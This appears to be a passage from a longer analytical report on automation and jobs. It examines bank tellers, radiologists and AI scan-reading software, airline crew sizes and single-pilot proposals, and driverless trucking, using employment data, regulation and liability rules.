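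As evidence, Oks points out that the number of commercial bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and has since fallen by nearly 30 percent, with most of the closures in wealthier areas, where people took up digital banking first. Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Its headcount, which includes staff outside its branches, fell from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018. Schickling (2026), an economist at the investment firm Vanguard, makes a similar argument in the *Fortune* article *Vanguard Chief Economist*, saying that mobile banking automated "the entire trip to a bank". The share of bank customers who said they banked mainly at branches fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025.

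The decline in teller jobs matches the spread of mobile banking less closely than Oks suggests. He treats teller employment as roughly flat from 2007 to 2010, which is true of the full-time series, but the employer count shows that a tenth of teller jobs had gone by May 2011, when mobile banking was still new. The financial crisis and the mergers that followed are likelier causes of those early losses. The full-time series also drops by 15 percent in the year after 2010. Customers cannot have changed their habits that quickly, so part of the drop may be survey noise.

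Branch closures cannot explain most of the early decline either. In the decade from 2006, the number of branches of banks, savings associations and credit unions fell by only 3.7 percent, according to Banking Exchange's *Brand, branches and bodies*, while the number of full-time tellers fell by 24 percent. Nearly all of that loss therefore came from fewer tellers per branch. Closures account for more of the decline over the whole period. If branches per head have fallen by 30 percent since 2009 and the population has grown by about a tenth, the number of branches has fallen by a little over a fifth, about half the percentage fall in tellers since 2007. Phones could have caused the rest of the decline too, since a branch with fewer visitors needs fewer tellers. But in that case banks cut tellers' jobs for years in branches that stayed open, whereas Oks's argument would lead one to expect them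 to abandon the branches first.

It is also unclear why the phone would have mattered so much more than the home computer. Online banking dates from the 1990s, and a reader of Oks's essay pointed out that it was already common in 2005, when the number of tellers was still growing. One answer is that customers could not deposit cheques through a home computer. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* credits the Check 21 Act, which Congress passed in 2003, with helping to make deposits by phone possible. Schickling adds a 2000 law that gave electronic signatures the same legal force as ink ones. Without these laws, customers would still have had to visit a branch for some of their banking, however good the apps were.

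The BLS expects the decline to continue, from 339,200 tellers in 2025 to 294,500 in 2035, a fall of 13 percent, while employment in all occupations grows by 3 percent. Its reasons include both kinds of change that Oks distinguishes. Customers who use online banking and deposit cheques by phone will visit less, and banks will have fewer branches. In the remaining branches, the BLS expects better cash machines to issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, and video kiosks to let one teller serve customers at several locations. Such task automation did not cut total employment while the number of branches was growing, but with fewer branches nothing offsets it. Banks will still need to fill about 26,800 teller jobs a year, all to replace people who retire or move to other work.

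## Radiologists and software that reads scans

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years, or ten at most, AI would do better than people at the same tasks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that Hinton qualified this in 2025, saying he had been speaking only about image analysis. He now expects radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient.

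The ten years ran out in 2026, and American hospitals were still struggling to hire enough radiologists.

### Headcount, training and pay

A Yale group led by Ajay Malhotra produced the most complete counts, which the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports in *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*.

| | First year | Last year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 (2010) | 38,306 (2022) | +12 percent |
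| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 (2010) | 11.5 (2022) | +4 percent |
| Training places offered | 1,090 (2010) | 1,449 (2025) | +33 percent |
| Doctors in training | 4,584 (2010) | 5,630 (2024) | +23 percent |

Population growth accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in practising radiologists. Other counts cover different years. The American College of Radiology (ACR) reports growth of 17.3 percent from 2014 to 2023, and the economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number had grown by about 10 percent in ten years.

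These numbers are a weaker test of Hinton's forecast than they look. Radiologists often train for five or six years after medical school, so hardly anyone who chose the specialty after his speech was practising by 2022. The number of training places also limits how many people can enter the profession. If software had cut the need for radiologists by a few percent, the first effects would have been shorter queues and fewer vacancies rather than a fall in the number of radiologists.

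Vacancies and pay respond faster, and both suggest strong demand. RadBoard, a recruiting platform, found 7,469 open postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 were more than 60 days old. The average salary was $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives a slightly earlier average of $520,000, 48 percent above the 2015 level. Consumer prices rose by about a third in that time, so radiologists' real pay rose by roughly a tenth, whereas tellers' real pay fell even while banks were still hiring them. However, a June report summarised in Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) found that the shortage was real but smaller and more local than people had believed.

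Training programmes offered a record 1,478 places in 2026, 5 percent more than the year before, but fewer people applied, according to Radiology Business' *News Alert* (2026). Figures from APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, show that applications per diagnostic programme have fallen by a third since 2023. Each applicant now sends about 20 percent fewer applications, so the number of applicants has fallen by about 15 percent. Some radiologists worry that talk of AI is putting students off. If so, Hinton's forecast has made the shortage slightly worse.

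### Accuracy in tests and in hospitals

Hinton was largely right about how well software would perform on tests. In 2017, a year after his speech, researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine.

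Most of these products do one task on one kind of image, such as detecting lung nodules on a chest CT scan. Mousa points out that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but only a minority of the scans Americans get. Developers need many labelled examples, so they build for common scans with a standard view. Few products exist for ultrasound, which has no standard view.

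Accuracy drops when a model moves to a new hospital, by as much as 20 percentage points. Hospitals use different scanners and record data differently, and a model can come to depend on the practices of the hospital that supplied its training images. Among models in 2024 whose makers disclosed the number of test sites, 38 percent had been tested at only one hospital. Developers also tend to leave blurred, dark and ambiguous images out of their training sets, although radiologists have to read those too. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

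The longest record of routine use of software that reads scans comes from mammography. In 1998 the FDA approved programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms, after trials in which radiologists did better with them than without. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, began paying an extra $7 per screening mammogram for their use in 2001. By 2010 radiologists used such programs on about 74 percent of American mammograms.

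Researchers looked at 430,000 mammograms that 200,000 women had at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics had started using the software. Doctors there did 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancers. A later review compared the software with a second human reader. The software led doctors to call back 10 percent more patients without raising the detection rate, while a second reader found more cancers and slightly reduced the callbacks. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018, and for most of those twenty years the payment seems to explain the software's popularity better than its results do.

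Part of the trouble was how doctors reacted to the software. In a 2004 trial, 20 breast-screening specialists who read a set of mammograms with the software's marks found barely half of the cancers, while another group who read the same films without the marks found 68 percent. The difference was largest for cancers the software had missed, so the specialists apparently assumed that an unmarked film showed no cancer. Some of the gap may come from differences between the readers, because the two groups were made up of different people.

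Current models are far better than the programs of 1998, so the mammography results are little guide to their accuracy, but the human reaction persists. Knowable Magazine describes research in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing a wrong prediction from AI. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025), a Stanford professor of radiology, finds only weak evidence that detection software saves time on chest X-rays and none for other kinds of scan. Yee (2026), in *Week in Review*, mentions a study in which AI flagged more lung nodules on CT scans but did not shorten the reading. Langlotz told Imaging Technology News that radiologists have to track down every mark and decide whether it is real (*Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026)).

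The software is becoming less narrow. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a chest X-ray program that locates lung nodules, collapsed lungs, abnormalities in the middle of the chest and several other problems at once. It is reportedly one of the first such products built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular uses (Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Programs like this weaken the argument that a radiologist needs dozens of separate tools, but a physician still reads the scan and signs the report.

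### Approval and payment rules

The FDA distinguishes between assistive and autonomous imaging software. An assistive program may mark a suspicious area or move an urgent scan up the queue, but a licensed physician must read the scan and sign the report. The maker only has to show that the program performs as well as products already on the market. An autonomous program reports without a physician, and its maker must also show that it will reject scans it cannot handle, such as a blurred image or one from an unfamiliar scanner. Mousa says the bar is higher because no human checks the results, so a hidden fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

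One of the few autonomous products in the United States is IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. It accepts only adults not already diagnosed with the condition, and it needs two photographs of at least 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If glare or poor focus spoils them, it has to stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist. Such limits suit a photograph of one organ, taken in one way to answer one question, but they are much harder to apply to a CT scan of the abdomen, which a doctor might order for any of a dozen reasons.

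Payment rules are separate from FDA approval. Medicare and Medicaid, the public scheme for people on low incomes, pay for a radiology examination only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A hospital could therefore buy an approved autonomous program and lose its fee for every Medicare or Medicaid patient whose scan only the program read. State law can also be a barrier. Hospital managers in New York want the state to change its rules to let software read images without a radiologist.

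A signature rule keeps some human labour in every scan, so the automated share of labour, *s*, in the employment formula at the start of the report stays below 1. That share could still be close to 1, because a physician might spend thirty seconds on a scan before signing rather than ten minutes. If software drafts the whole report and physicians come to trust it, the rule will still require a physician for every scan but will protect far fewer hours of work.

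FDA and Medicare rules have probably mattered less so far than the debate suggests. For most of the decade, no company had a program that could read an ordinary mix of scans without help, so there was little for the rules to block, though they may have discouraged companies from trying to build one. They matter more now that software is approaching the point where some hospitals would use it alone.

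### Malpractice insurance

Diagnostic errors lead to about a third of malpractice payouts in American medicine, and patients often sue radiologists. Insurers expect software to make very large claims more likely, because the same fault can harm many patients. Mousa quotes a clause now common in their contracts, under which "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". The insurer Berkley calls its version the "Absolute AI Exclusion". Under such a clause, a hospital that let a program sign reports would have to pay any damages itself.

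Software makers can take on the risk themselves. Digital Diagnostics, the maker of IDx-DR, carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the program's mistakes, provided they used it exactly as its FDA label prescribes. Liability is therefore more like a cost than a ban, one that a company can pay if it trusts its product enough. Most companies do not offer to. Seth writes in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* that vendors explicitly disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis, leaving the hospital, doctor and vendor to argue over who is at fault. Seth is a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which sells reporting software to radiologists and so benefits if hospitals keep them.

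Few hospitals have had an autonomous program to insure, which makes it hard to tell how many the exclusions have deterred.

### How much of the job is reading scans

The best-known figure for how radiologists spend their time comes from a 2012 study, which followed 14 staff radiologists at three Canadian hospitals and found that they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, talking to other doctors, teaching, and checking which scans doctors had ordered and how technologists should perform them. On this evidence, software that read every scan perfectly would still leave radiologists with most of their work.

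Langlotz averaged that study with another, which followed a single trainee in brain imaging, and concluded that radiologists spend 66.7 percent of their time performing and interpreting examinations. His category is broader than the one behind the 36 percent figure because it includes procedures and writing reports. It is probably the better category for judging automation, since software can also draft reports. Only 0.2 percent of the time went to communicating with patients, so the common argument that radiologists keep their jobs because they comfort and counsel people does not apply to most of them. It applies better to interventional radiologists, who use images to guide procedures such as opening a blocked artery.

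Both studies were small and short, and mostly covered teaching hospitals. As a reader of Mousa's essay objected, many radiologists now read scans from home and have little contact with colleagues or patients. Langlotz therefore also tried a figure of 80 percent. Jeff Chang, a radiologist who co-founded Rad AI, says reporting used to take 75 to 80 percent of the day, although his company sells software to speed up reporting.

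Suppose software did all the reading and left radiologists' other tasks as they were. To keep radiologists' total hours level, the number of scans would have to grow by 56 percent if reading is 36 percent of the job, triple if it is 66.7 percent, and grow to five times its current level if it is 80 percent. Herpfer argues that doctors spend the time they save on their other tasks. That works while a hospital has a backlog of those tasks, but once the backlog is gone, the hospital could cover the same work with fewer radiologists.

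### The growth in scans

Radiology has already had one big gain in productivity. In the early 2000s hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital each radiologist's output rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and by 98 percent for CT within a year of the change. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. From 2000 to 2008 the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent. Patients did not see doctors correspondingly more often, but each visit led to more imaging.

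Mousa attributes the growth to shorter waits for results. This is a form of the Jevons paradox in which demand rises because of a shorter wait rather than a lower price. After the change, the median time to report an X-ray fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients whom emergency departments had sent home, and from 84 hours to 35 for patients in hospital beds. Doctors order more scans when they can get results sooner, and trauma teams began to scan the whole body routinely, which they had previously done only in exceptional cases.

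However, the numbers do not show that the switch from film gave radiologists more work. If output per radiologist rose 27 percent, hospitals doing 60 percent more scans would need 26 percent more radiologists per insured patient. If it rose 98 percent, they would need 19 percent fewer. The actual effect depends on the mix of scans and on how much work each one requires, which was also changing. At one medical centre the number of images rose from 9.2 million in 1999 to 94.2 million in 2010 (Radiology Today, 2026), probably mainly because newer scanners produce many more images per examination. Scanners were also getting faster in these years, so the switch from film explains only part of the extra demand.

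The best evidence for the period since Hinton's speech is a study in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* of more than 46 million examinations by nearly 1,600 radiologists at about 170 American sites. According to Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*, the number of examinations rose by about 31 percent between 2018 and early 2024, while the number of working radiologists rose by nearly 24 percent. The average radiologist read 49.1 examinations a day at the start and 49.4 at the end.

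Radiologists varied widely around the average. The busiest quarter went from 56.6 examinations a day to 73.9 and also worked more days, while the bottom quarter fell from nearly 79 to 54. The totals are also not fully consistent. If 24 percent more radiologists each worked about 5 percent fewer days at the same daily output, total output would have grown about 19 percent, not 31. The daily figures probably cover a narrower group, since only 671 of the radiologists worked full-time throughout. The sites are a sample, so the 24 percent does not measure national growth.

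### How much of the growth is due to AI

The JACR study shows almost no change in how much radiologists read per day over the years in which hundreds of AI products reached the market. If AI had raised demand by making scans cheaper or faster to read, radiologists should have read more per day. Examinations may have become harder while software helped radiologists keep pace, but then AI would have kept labour per scan steady rather than reducing it.

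Waiting times also rose, which is evidence against the explanation that faster results increased demand. In Medicare claims, the time between a scan and its reading rose by 177 percent from 2014 to 2024, and 92 percent of the increase came after 2021 (AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*). Doctors ordered more scans when film disappeared because results came sooner, but in the past few years they have ordered more even though results came later. Quiroz-Gutierrez credits AI tools with part of the rise in demand because they have made imaging faster and cheaper to produce. Software that shortens the time in the scanner could have had this effect, but the effect is so far hard to see in the work of the people who read the scans.

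An ageing population explains some of the growth, but not most of the recent rise. The Neiman Health Policy Institute projected that population growth and ageing would increase imaging by 17 to 27 percent by 2055, depending on the type of scan (Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*). Imaging grew by more than that in about six years at the sites in the JACR study. Wider health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010 probably contributed too, but it cannot explain all the growth, because England has had public health care for everyone since 1948 and its demand for CT and MRI scans has grown by 10 percent a year since 2013 (*The role of AI in mitigating the impact of radiologist shortages*).

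The remaining explanation is that doctors order more scans for the same patients. Hall (2026), in *Study Shows 45 Percent Increase in Emergency Department Neuroimaging*, reports on nearly four million emergency visits between 2016 and 2025. For every 1,000 visits, CT scans of the head rose by a third and CT scans of the head and neck by 77 percent. One reason is better scanners. Another is defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Guidelines and recommendations for radiologist staffing, education and training* attributes to defensive medicine part of the 20 to 30 percent of imaging that does not benefit patients. Fear of liability may therefore be keeping radiologists employed both by adding scans and by keeping a physician responsible for each one.

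Because training places were limited, the rising demand led to higher pay and longer queues. The share of radiologists leaving the profession each year also rose, from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022. With a fixed intake, more departures and 5 percent more work each year, the specialty would have had a shortage with or without AI. The record since 2016 shows that Hinton's timing was wrong, but it is poor evidence that automation creates jobs for radiologists, because hospitals have not yet automated much of the work.

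### Could hospitals already replace radiologists?

Mitchell Katz, who runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, said at a forum on 25 March 2026 that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulations. He proposed a narrower change, in which software would read mammograms first and radiologists would check those it found abnormal. Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system* reports that the heads of two other New York hospital groups supported him. One of them, David Lubarsky, said that for women not at high risk, his system's software is wrong only about three times in 10,000 when it calls a mammogram negative.

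Screening finds roughly five cancers per 1,000 women, so a program that called every mammogram negative would be wrong only about 50 times in 10,000. Three errors in 10,000 is much better, but it may still mean missing several percent of the cancers. The fair comparison is with the number of cancers radiologists miss in the same women.

Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said that reading by AI alone would immediately lead to harm and death. The Doctors Council, which represents physicians in Katz's own hospitals, also objected. Jack Brunner, the director of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, argued that the savings would be small (AuntMinnie's *ARRS*). Radiologists' labour makes up less than 1 percent of his department's annual budget of $9.2 billion, so dismissing all of them would save at most $92 million a year, and the department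 expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years. Brunner also doubted that the technology was ready, and expected lawyers and lobbyists to fight any change in the rules.

Brunner's figure weakens Katz's case for large savings. It also weakens the case that cheap AI reading will lead to many more scans, since scans cannot get much cheaper if radiologists account for only a small share of their cost. That share is larger for one scan than for a whole health system, which also pays for surgery, wards and clinics. Any increase in demand would have to come mainly from speed, as it did after the move away from film.

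Each side is right about what the software can do, but for different scans. Screening mammograms support Katz best, since nearly all are normal and radiologists check every one for the same disease. Nobody in the dispute produced comparable results for the complicated CT and MRI scans that take up much of a radiologist's day. *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now* reports that Stanford researchers found AI imaging tools making up diagnoses for X-rays they had never analysed.

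### Software that clears scans alone

On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced that its software had received a CE mark for closing breast screening cases without a radiologist. The mark allows the software to be sold in the European Union. The software reports the mammograms it classifies as clearly normal and sends every other one to at least one radiologist (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). The approval covers only organised population screening and excludes women with symptoms.

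European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and Vara estimates that 97 percent turn out normal. The reduction in readings depends on how many of those the software can close with enough confidence. If it closed half, the readings per 100 women would fall from 200 to between 50 and 100, depending on whether one or two radiologists read the rest. Langlotz cites studies in which software could safely set aside up to half of screening mammograms and up to 40 percent of outpatient X-rays. Once people had read the remainder, accuracy was as good as or better than that of radiologists alone. Vara's main study supports this less directly because it tested a different way of using the software.

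Automatic drafting of reports is the other change that could save many hours. In November 2026 the FDA gave its Breakthrough Device Designation to a drafting program from Harrison.ai. The designation is meant to speed up review and is not a clearance (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)).

Langlotz forecast how AI would change radiologists' hours over the next five years. He took 15 kinds of AI application, estimated how much each would change the time radiologists spend on each task, and multiplied the effects together. He often found no published measurements and relied on his own judgment instead. His main case assumes that report drafting makes interpretation 20 percent more productive and that software clears half of mammograms and 40 percent of X-rays without a radiologist. It predicts a 33 percent cut in radiologists' hours, with a range of 14 to 49 percent,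 but he expects the growth in scans to more than make up for it.

His figures do not quite support that. To offset a 33 percent cut, the number of scans would have to rise by 49 percent in five years, or 8.3 percent a year. At the pace of the JACR study, it would rise by about 25 percent, and total hours would fall by 16 percent. Langlotz points to CT and MRI scans, which have nearly doubled in a decade, but even if all imaging grew that fast, hours would fall by about 5 percent. The present shortage could absorb a 5 percent drop, and perhaps most of a 16 percent drop. Langlotz also thinks his estimate is near the top of the likely range, because hospitals will adopt the tools in stages and some will resist letting software clear scans alone.

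## Airline pilots and truck drivers

Airline pilots and truck drivers both control a vehicle, usually on a route planned in advance. Frey and Osborne put the probability of computerisation at 0.18 for pilots and 0.79 for heavy truck drivers. Yet autopilots have done most of the flying on airliners for decades, while driverless heavy trucks began regular runs on American interstates only in 2025.

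According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of airline and commercial pilots grew from roughly 120,000 in 2014 to a little over 150,000 in 2023. In its employer survey, the number of heavy truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2015 to just over 2 million in 2023. Pilots kept their jobs mainly because safety rules set how many of them an airliner must carry. Self-driving trucks did not work well enough to replace truck drivers.

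### What the autopilot does

An autopilot holds an aircraft's speed, height and heading, and on a modern airliner it follows a route that the pilots enter into the flight computer before departure. Pilots usually switch it on within minutes of take-off and can leave it on until the approach. An aircraft can also land automatically by following radio beams from the runway, even in fog that hides the runway from the crew. Airlines have used automatic landing since the 1960s, although pilots still make most landings by hand. An Airbus A350 has also taxied, taken off and landed itself while two pilots kept their hands just off the controls, according to the magazine FLYER.

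Pilots still have to talk to controllers, steer around storms, deal with failures and decide where to land if the destination closes, but under the present rules airlines would not need fewer pilots even if the autopilot did all of this. A three-hour flight with two pilots takes six hours of pilots' time whether they steer or watch the instruments. Because labour per flight depends on the size of the crew, automation can take over most of the flying while the automated share of labour, *s* in the employment formula, stays at zero. The number of pilots rises and falls with the number of flights.

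### From three in the cockpit to two

Long-haul airliners once carried radio operators, navigators and flight engineers as well as pilots. Airlines dropped the flight engineer, who monitored the engines, fuel and other systems, last. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) describes how the post came and went in the United States. Pan American began carrying mechanics on some aircraft in 1933 to make repairs in flight or at remote stops. By 1947 the airlines argued that domestic flights no longer needed any of the engineer's old duties. Pilots and engineers replied that a third person would help with heavier traffic, constant radio calls and more complicated aircraft.

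After a series of accidents, the government sided with the unions. From 1948 every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds had to carry a flight engineer. The first American passenger jets, the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8, were heavy enough to fall under the rule. McLucas and colleagues note that military versions and those of foreign airlines did without the third position, so the American rule required it, rather than the aircraft.

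In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of the crew's workload. It certified the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. But the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest American pilots' union, wanted three people in the 737, and in 1970 arbitrators ordered United Airlines to keep three for its next union contract. Three other airlines followed. Aloha Airlines won the right to fly with two in 1971 because it flew in fair weather and light traffic. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and the dispute lasted until 1979. United flew the 737 with three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

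ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* says instead that Boeing required a crew of three in the first 737s, partly because of the union's policy. That is hard to reconcile with the FAA's certification of the plane for two. In both accounts, labour relations kept the engineer in the cockpit after the law had stopped requiring one.

The union then objected to the FAA's decision in 1980 to let two pilots fly a new version of the DC-9. President Reagan set up McLucas's task force as part of an agreement that averted a walkout, The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported. Jets with two-person crews had flown since the mid-1960s and made 42 percent of scheduled passenger departures in 1980. That year, the scheduled airlines made more than four million flights without a fatal passenger accident. McLucas and colleagues concluded that aircraft with two-person crews had at least as good a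 safety record as those with three, and that safety did not justify a third person on the DC-9 or on the Boeing 757 and 767, then in development. They found individual pilots' opinions unreliable, because pilots used to crews of three tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those used to two did not.

If the other 58 percent of departures in 1980 had crews of three, the average crew was 2.58 people. Moving to crews of two everywhere would cut labour per flight by 22 percent, so flights would have to increase by 29 percent to keep the number of cockpit jobs level. Departures by American airlines rose by well over half between 1980 and 2000, so the total could grow even as the flight engineer's job disappeared. Official statistics make this loss harder to see because they still count airline pilots, copilots and flight engineers as one occupation.

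Smaller crews probably did little to cause that growth in flying. If cockpit pay was a tenth of the cost of a flight, cutting the crew from three to two would lower the fare by about 3 percent, and the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 12 for the extra passengers to make up for the lost jobs. Higher incomes, more efficient aircraft and the deregulation of fares in 1978 are much more likely causes.

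### One pilot at the controls

European rules require two pilots on any jet and on any airliner with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of pilots on long flights. Flights with a single pilot from start to finish might come later. EASA commissioned a study from a group led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, which reviewed the medical literature, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators.

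Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that manufacturers could not yet show that this would be as safe as flying with two. Most of the problems come from what the second pilot does besides flying:

- A pilot who falls ill may not be able to call for help. In one simulation, a colleague in the next seat took about 90 seconds on average to notice. Cameras and heart monitors detect illness less reliably, especially when it is gradual or partial.
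- Two pilots check each other's decisions. In one simulator test, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back.
- A pilot who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. The simulator trials did not find that this harmed the crew's performance, but few pilots took part.
- The pilot flying could not leave the seat. The solo periods would last 120 to 150 minutes, and healthy pilots go a little more than two hours on average between visits to the toilet.

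The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems, so the result applies to today's cockpits and leaves open what a new design could do. EASA has responded by shifting its rulemaking to "smart cockpit" aids for two-pilot crews, such as monitors of alertness and illness. The trade publication AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts* (2025) attributes the pause partly to union opposition. EASA itself cites the research, and the problems listed above would exist even without unions.

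ALPA's *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) nevertheless opposes any crew smaller than two on passenger and cargo flights. ALPA argues that performance suffers as one pilot's workload rises, particularly when something goes wrong. It also argues that two people side by side can coordinate through small signs such as a nod, and that the pilot who is not flying watches the other for errors. The European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, says solo cruising is meant to stretch the legal limits on pilots' working hours. Rutten and colleagues partly support this point, since they expected no financial benefit for airlines unless regulators relaxed those limits. Airlines would therefore need two rule changes to benefit financially, one to allow solo cruising and one to relax the limits on hours.

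The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) fought for three-person cockpit crews until the early 1980s and now treats two pilots as the minimum. Its earlier defeat is weak evidence that it is also wrong to oppose single-pilot cockpits, because removing the flight engineer still left two pilots who could check each other and take over if one collapsed. Removing one of those pilots would leave the other without a backup.

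The history also shows that a rule can outlast the reason for it. The weight limit kept flight engineers on domestic aircraft for 17 years after airlines had called them unnecessary, and contracts kept some for another 16. The government eventually changed the limit, and 15 years of flights with two pilots removed the remaining doubts. Nobody can collect a similar record for large jets with one pilot, because the current rule forbids those flights. Manufacturers have to rely on simulators and on testing new systems with two pilots aboard, which makes the rule slow to change even if the technology improves quickly. Both rules and the tasks that still need a pilot protect pilots' jobs, but how long the protection lasts depends on the rules.

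### The forecasts for truck drivers

Truck driving looked easier to automate than most jobs. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes it as a task that seems well defined because it is mostly driving down a highway on a known route. In 2016, President Obama's economic advisers estimated that driverless vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. A year later, the International Transport Forum, a body linked to the OECD, warned that driverless trucks could make up to 4.4 million of 6.4 million drivers in Europe and the United States redundant by 2030.

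Some of the alarm came from counting too many drivers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that some writers put three million truck drivers at risk, using a broad category that includes drivers who also sell goods. Only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers or did other local work that driverless trucks suit badly. Even long-haul drivers do more than steer, since they also inspect the truck, secure the load, refuel and deal with breakdowns.

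But these points do not explain why the number of drivers grew by about a fifth between 2015 and 2023. Almost no freight moved without a driver in those years, so *s* in the employment formula was still practically zero and there was no displacement for rising demand to offset. The number of drivers grew because Americans wanted more goods moved, and that growth is not evidence of what will happen to drivers once driverless trucks work. The same would be true of growth in any job that a forecaster had wrongly judged to be at risk.

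Texas shows that the law was not the main obstacle to driverless trucks. The state legalized driverless vehicles in 2017, but heavy trucks did not begin regular driverless freight runs on its interstates until 2025. In between, Paxton writes, the industry became a "graveyard of failed startups". A forecast can be wrong about timing and still be right about the outcome, and the 2030 deadline has not yet passed.

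### Driverless freight in late 2026

Aurora, the best-known driverless trucking company, runs trucks without drivers on the 240 miles of interstate between Dallas and Houston. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, was the technology chief of Google's self-driving car project (Fung, 2026, *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler*). By June 2026 Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles. If a long-haul driver covers about 100,000 miles a year, four or five drivers could cover that distance in a year.

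The company now plans to grow much faster. In July it put a second generation of trucks into commercial service, with cheaper hardware designed to last a million miles (Lockridge, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, 2026). Its manufacturing partner, Roush, aims to build them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). The haulier Hirschbach has agreed in outline to add 500 in 2027 and 2028. Competitors are expanding too, and Volvo and its partners have also launched a service in Texas (FleetOwner, *Autonomous notes*, 2026).

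Aurora expects to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026, bringing in about $80 million a year at a price of at least $2 a mile, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 中财网. At that price, the trucks would drive up to 40 million miles a year, or 200,000 each, twice what one person drives. They would do the work of about 400 drivers, or 0.02 percent of the occupation. Adding a thousand trucks each year would replace about 0.1 percent of drivers annually, far less than normal turnover. National employment figures could therefore keep looking healthy for several years after the technology started to work.

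The same targets suggest that cheaper freight would not save many jobs if the trucks spread. Aurora wants at least 85 cents a mile from customers who buy their own trucks and pay only for the automated driver, compared with $2 for the whole service, which implies that driving is roughly two-fifths of the cost of a haul. If driverless trucks took over 40 percent of drivers' work, the elasticity of demand for freight would have to be about 2.9 to keep employment level, even if the automated driver were free and hauliers passed on the whole saving. If the automated driver instead cost 85 cents a mile and the human one a dollar, freight prices would fall by only about 3 percent, and the elasticity would have to be about 17. Driverless trucks could save more by not stopping to rest, as federal rules require drivers to do after 11 hours at the wheel. But the trip from Dallas to Houston takes about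 four hours, so this advantage will matter mainly on longer routes.

California has been slower than Texas. It issued its first permits to test heavy driverless trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and Kodiak. The permits came days after the Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). A test permit is several steps away from regular freight service, so a court or legislature could still delay the trucks there, as the pilots' unions delayed the two-person crew.

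### Robotaxis and the California freeway order

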